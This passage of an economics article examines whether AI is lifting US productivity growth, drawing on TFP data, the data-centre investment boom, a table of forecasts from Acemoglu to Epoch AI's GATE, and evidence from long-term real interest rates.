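| Period | Labour productivity growth, percent a year | TFP growth, percent a year |
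|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 2000–2007 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 2019–2025 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 2024 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 2025 | 2.2 | 0.8 |

Both measures have recovered from the weak 2010s, but neither has gone beyond its earlier range. Income growth of 4 percent a year would require TFP growth of about 2.7 percent, more than three times the 2025 figure.

The data can't completely rule out such a trend. In *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), from FRED, a public database of economic statistics, TFP growth from 2021 to 2025 was 3.9, −1.1, 1.6, 1.5 and 0.8 percent. The average is 1.3 percent, and two standard errors above that is 2.9. But nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the first two years, when the economy was still recovering from the pandemic. Growth was well below 2.7 percent in each of the last three years.

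The most striking recent figure is a 5.0 percent rise in output per hour at nonfinancial corporations in the year to the third quarter of 2026. These corporations make up about two thirds of the economy. Productivity in business as a whole rose by 2.4 percent, so if both figures are right, it must have fallen by more than 2 percent in the rest of business. It seems more likely that much of the gap comes from differences in how statisticians measure the two sectors. Manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1 percent.

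### Building data centres is not the same as using AI

Brown attributes the upward revision of third-quarter GDP to consumer spending and business investment, including the AI buildout and software. Spending on the AI buildout raises GDP as soon as it happens, whether or not the AI turns out to be useful.

Suppose spending on data centres rises from 1 to 2 percent of GDP in one year. Growth that year is up to 1 percentage point higher, though less if the chips are imported or the builders would otherwise have built something else. If spending then stays at 2 percent of GDP, it adds nothing more to growth by this route. To keep growth high this way, investment has to keep rising as a share of GDP, and it can't do that forever.

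The new equipment also makes workers more productive. If it earns 30 percent of its cost each year and lasts five years, extra spending of 1 percent of GDP a year adds about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth for five years. After that, purchases only replace what has worn out, and output stays about 1.5 percent higher. This is a level effect, like that of a higher investment rate in Solow's model.

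Productivity gained by using AI should show up in TFP instead. Sytsma compares the 2010s with the period since 2023 and finds that capital per hour now adds about 0.9 points a year to labour productivity growth, up from 0.3, while TFP has improved only modestly. It would be natural to credit the data centres, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that the total amount of capital grew by 2.7 percent in 2025, in line with the previous four years. Hours worked have hardly grown, so capital per hour would have risen quickly even without an investment boom. (The 2025 figure is preliminary and may miss some of the boom.)

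TFP could be understating AI's effect so far. When a company builds a factory, statisticians count the cost as investment, which is part of output. When it retrains its staff and reorganises its work around AI, they count much of the cost as an ordinary expense. Workers are spending time on something valuable that doesn't appear in output, so measured productivity falls or stagnates, then rises once the reorganisation starts to increase output. Economists call this the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity plotted over time looks like a J.

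The J-curve is plausible, since electricity and computers both took decades to show up in the productivity figures. But if the J-curve is right, weak TFP growth, such as the 0.8 percent of 2025, is compatible with almost any view of AI, including that it is about to transform the economy and that it never will.

### What forecasters expect

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects predictions that range from a gain of less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to growth of 30 percent. The table below shows some of them, including the economist Daron Acemoglu's low estimate, a higher one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, and Epoch AI's simulation model GATE. It also includes an estimate that the AI company Anthropic made in November 2025 from 100,000 conversations with its model Claude.

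| Forecast | Published | Points added to annual growth | Temporary or permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 2023 | 1.5 | Temporary: ten years after wide adoption |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | 2023 | 1.7, plus 1 | The 1.7 lasts ten years; the extra 1 is permanent |
| Acemoglu | 2024 | At most 0.07 | Temporary: ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 2024 | 0.7–1.3 | Temporary: ten years |
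| OECD | 2025 | 0.4–1.3 | Temporary: about ten years |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 2025 | 0.15 | Almost entirely temporary |
| Anthropic | 2025 | 1.8 | Temporary: ten years |
| GATE | 2025 | About 27 by 2035 | Growth speeds up as automation spreads |

Acemoglu's figure is for TFP, and some of the others are for labour productivity. Aghion and Bunel multiply TFP gains by about 1.5 to compare them with labour productivity gains, because higher TFP eventually brings more investment. GATE's figure is for world output.

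Most of these forecasts are of a level effect. Penn Wharton, for example, expects AI to raise output by 1.5 percent by 2035 and nearly 3 percent by 2055, but only 3.7 percent by 2075. AI's effect on growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and then shrinks to about 0.04. The Congressional Budget Office is cautious too, since its projection of 1.8 percent GDP growth already includes some gain from AI.

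The forecasts from 2023 and 2024 can now be compared with what happened, though the comparison is mostly inconclusive. Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek started from productivity growth of 1.5 percent a year and imagined AI adding 18 percent to productivity over a decade. If that gain had been spread evenly, productivity growth would have been about 3.2 percent a year. It averaged 2.5 percent from 2023 to 2025, according to FRED. A slow start would explain the shortfall, and they didn't predict an even pace.

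Aghion and Bunel's highest estimate assumes that AI repeats Europe's experience with electricity in the 1920s, which would add 1.3 points to annual productivity growth starting in 2024. Labour productivity grew by an average of 2.6 percent in 2024 and 2025, 1.1 points faster than from 2007 to 2019 and close to that estimate. The Cleveland Fed thought generative AI was unlikely to have played much part in the gains up to 2024, and pointed to supply chains recovering from the pandemic and perhaps to remote work. With an annual standard deviation of 2 points, a two-year average has a standard error of 1.4 points, which is larger than the 1.1-point improvement.

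Acemoglu's forecast is practically impossible to check against national figures, because detecting an increase of 0.07 percentage points would take more than 3,000 years by the formula at the start. The forecast's assumptions are easier to check.

### Why the forecasts differ so much

Acemoglu multiplies four numbers: the share of tasks that AI could affect, the share of those that will be worth automating within ten years, the saving in labour costs on each, and labour's share of total costs:

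$$0.20 \times 0.23 \times 0.27 \times 0.57 \approx 0.007.$$

That is a gain of 0.7 percent over a decade. Because the numbers are multiplied together, moderate disagreements about each produce a large disagreement about the result. Doubling the first three raises the gain eightfold, to 5.7 percent, or nearly 0.6 percentage points a year. Aghion and Bunel use the same kind of formula with their own reading of the evidence and get a median of 0.68 points a year.

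The first three numbers are also dated. The 27 percent saving comes from early experiments with chatbots, and the 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision, a different kind of AI. Systems that can prove open mathematical conjectures can affect more tasks than those chatbots could. But better models don't necessarily lead to faster adoption, and Penn Wharton still used the 23 percent in 2025.

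Anthropic's estimate is higher mainly because it assumes that AI saves much more time. Claude estimated how long each task would have taken without AI, and its estimates implied a time saving of about 80 percent. Anthropic then assumed that the whole economy would adopt such tools within ten years. The calculation left out the time people spend checking the results, and it covered only tasks that people chose to bring to Claude. In January 2026, Anthropic allowed for tasks that Claude failed to complete, and the estimate fell to about 1 percentage point a year. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that AI won't improve for a decade, which is already false.

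All these methods start from a list of existing tasks and estimate how much cheaper AI will make them. They can only produce a level effect, because the savings stop growing once everyone has adopted the tools. Baily and colleagues get a permanent extra percentage point of growth by also assuming that AI speeds up innovation forever. In GATE, growth funds more computing power, which automates more tasks and raises growth again. GATE predicts 30 percent growth under its default settings, but Ege Erdil, who led the work, doesn't expect growth that fast in the United States within ten years.

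So the widest gap in the table comes from whether forecasters allow AI to do research and keep taking over new tasks, as it does in Jones and Tonetti's simulations, rather than from disagreement about how useful AI tools are. Experiments that measure how much time a tool saves can't settle whether AI will do those things.

### What interest rates can reveal

Investors have money at stake, so bond prices offer another way to look for expected growth. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. Firms that expect a boom also want to borrow to invest. Both should push up real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. In the standard model,

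$$r = \rho + \gamma g,$$

where $r$ is the real interest rate, $g$ is expected growth in consumption per person, and $\rho$ and $\gamma$ are the discount rate and the measure of risk aversion from Lucas's calculation. If $\gamma$ is 1, a permanent move from 2 to 4 percent growth raises the real rate by 2 points. If $\gamma$ is 2, it raises the rate by 4 points.

Interest rates on long-term bonds should rise before growth does. If investors became certain that growth would double in ten years' time, then with $\gamma$ at 1, the yearly return on a 30-year inflation-protected bond would have to rise by about 1.3 percentage points today, because the higher rate would apply to 20 of its 30 years. A rise that large would be easy to see. But if investors thought a doubling had only a 10 percent chance, the rise would be about 0.1 points, too small to distinguish from ordinary market movements. Low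 rates are therefore evidence against a widely expected doubling, but not much evidence for or against one that investors consider unlikely.

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish find that, across countries, higher growth expectations go with higher long-term real interest rates. In 2023 they argued that rates were too low for investors to be expecting transformative AI soon. They add that a rise in rates need not be good news, because people who think AI might kill everyone also have little reason to save for retirement.

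In a 2025 paper, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tested the effect of AI news more directly by examining American bond yields around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields, including those on inflation-protected bonds, typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard model, this means that investors lowered their expectations for consumption growth or saw extreme outcomes, good or bad, as less likely. A growing belief in a boom should have raised yields. However, the sample contains few releases, and a release moves prices only if the model is better or worse than investors expected. Yields could also fall if investors expected AI to raise output but saved more because they feared for their own jobs.

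Many other things move real rates. The yield on ten-year inflation-protected Treasury bonds rose from about −1 percent at the end of 2021 to more than 1 percent by late November 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The Federal Reserve was raising interest rates at the time to fight inflation. Government borrowing pushes rates up, and an ageing population that saves more can push them down. Spending on data centres also raises the demand for loans, even if the investment later disappoints.

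A rise in long-term interest rates in late 2026 would be just as hard to interpret. Consumer prices were 3.8 percent higher in October than a year earlier, and Brown notes that the strong economy could give the Federal Reserve more room to raise rates. The federal debt is also growing. Economists would have to separate out these influences before attributing higher long-term rates to expected growth.
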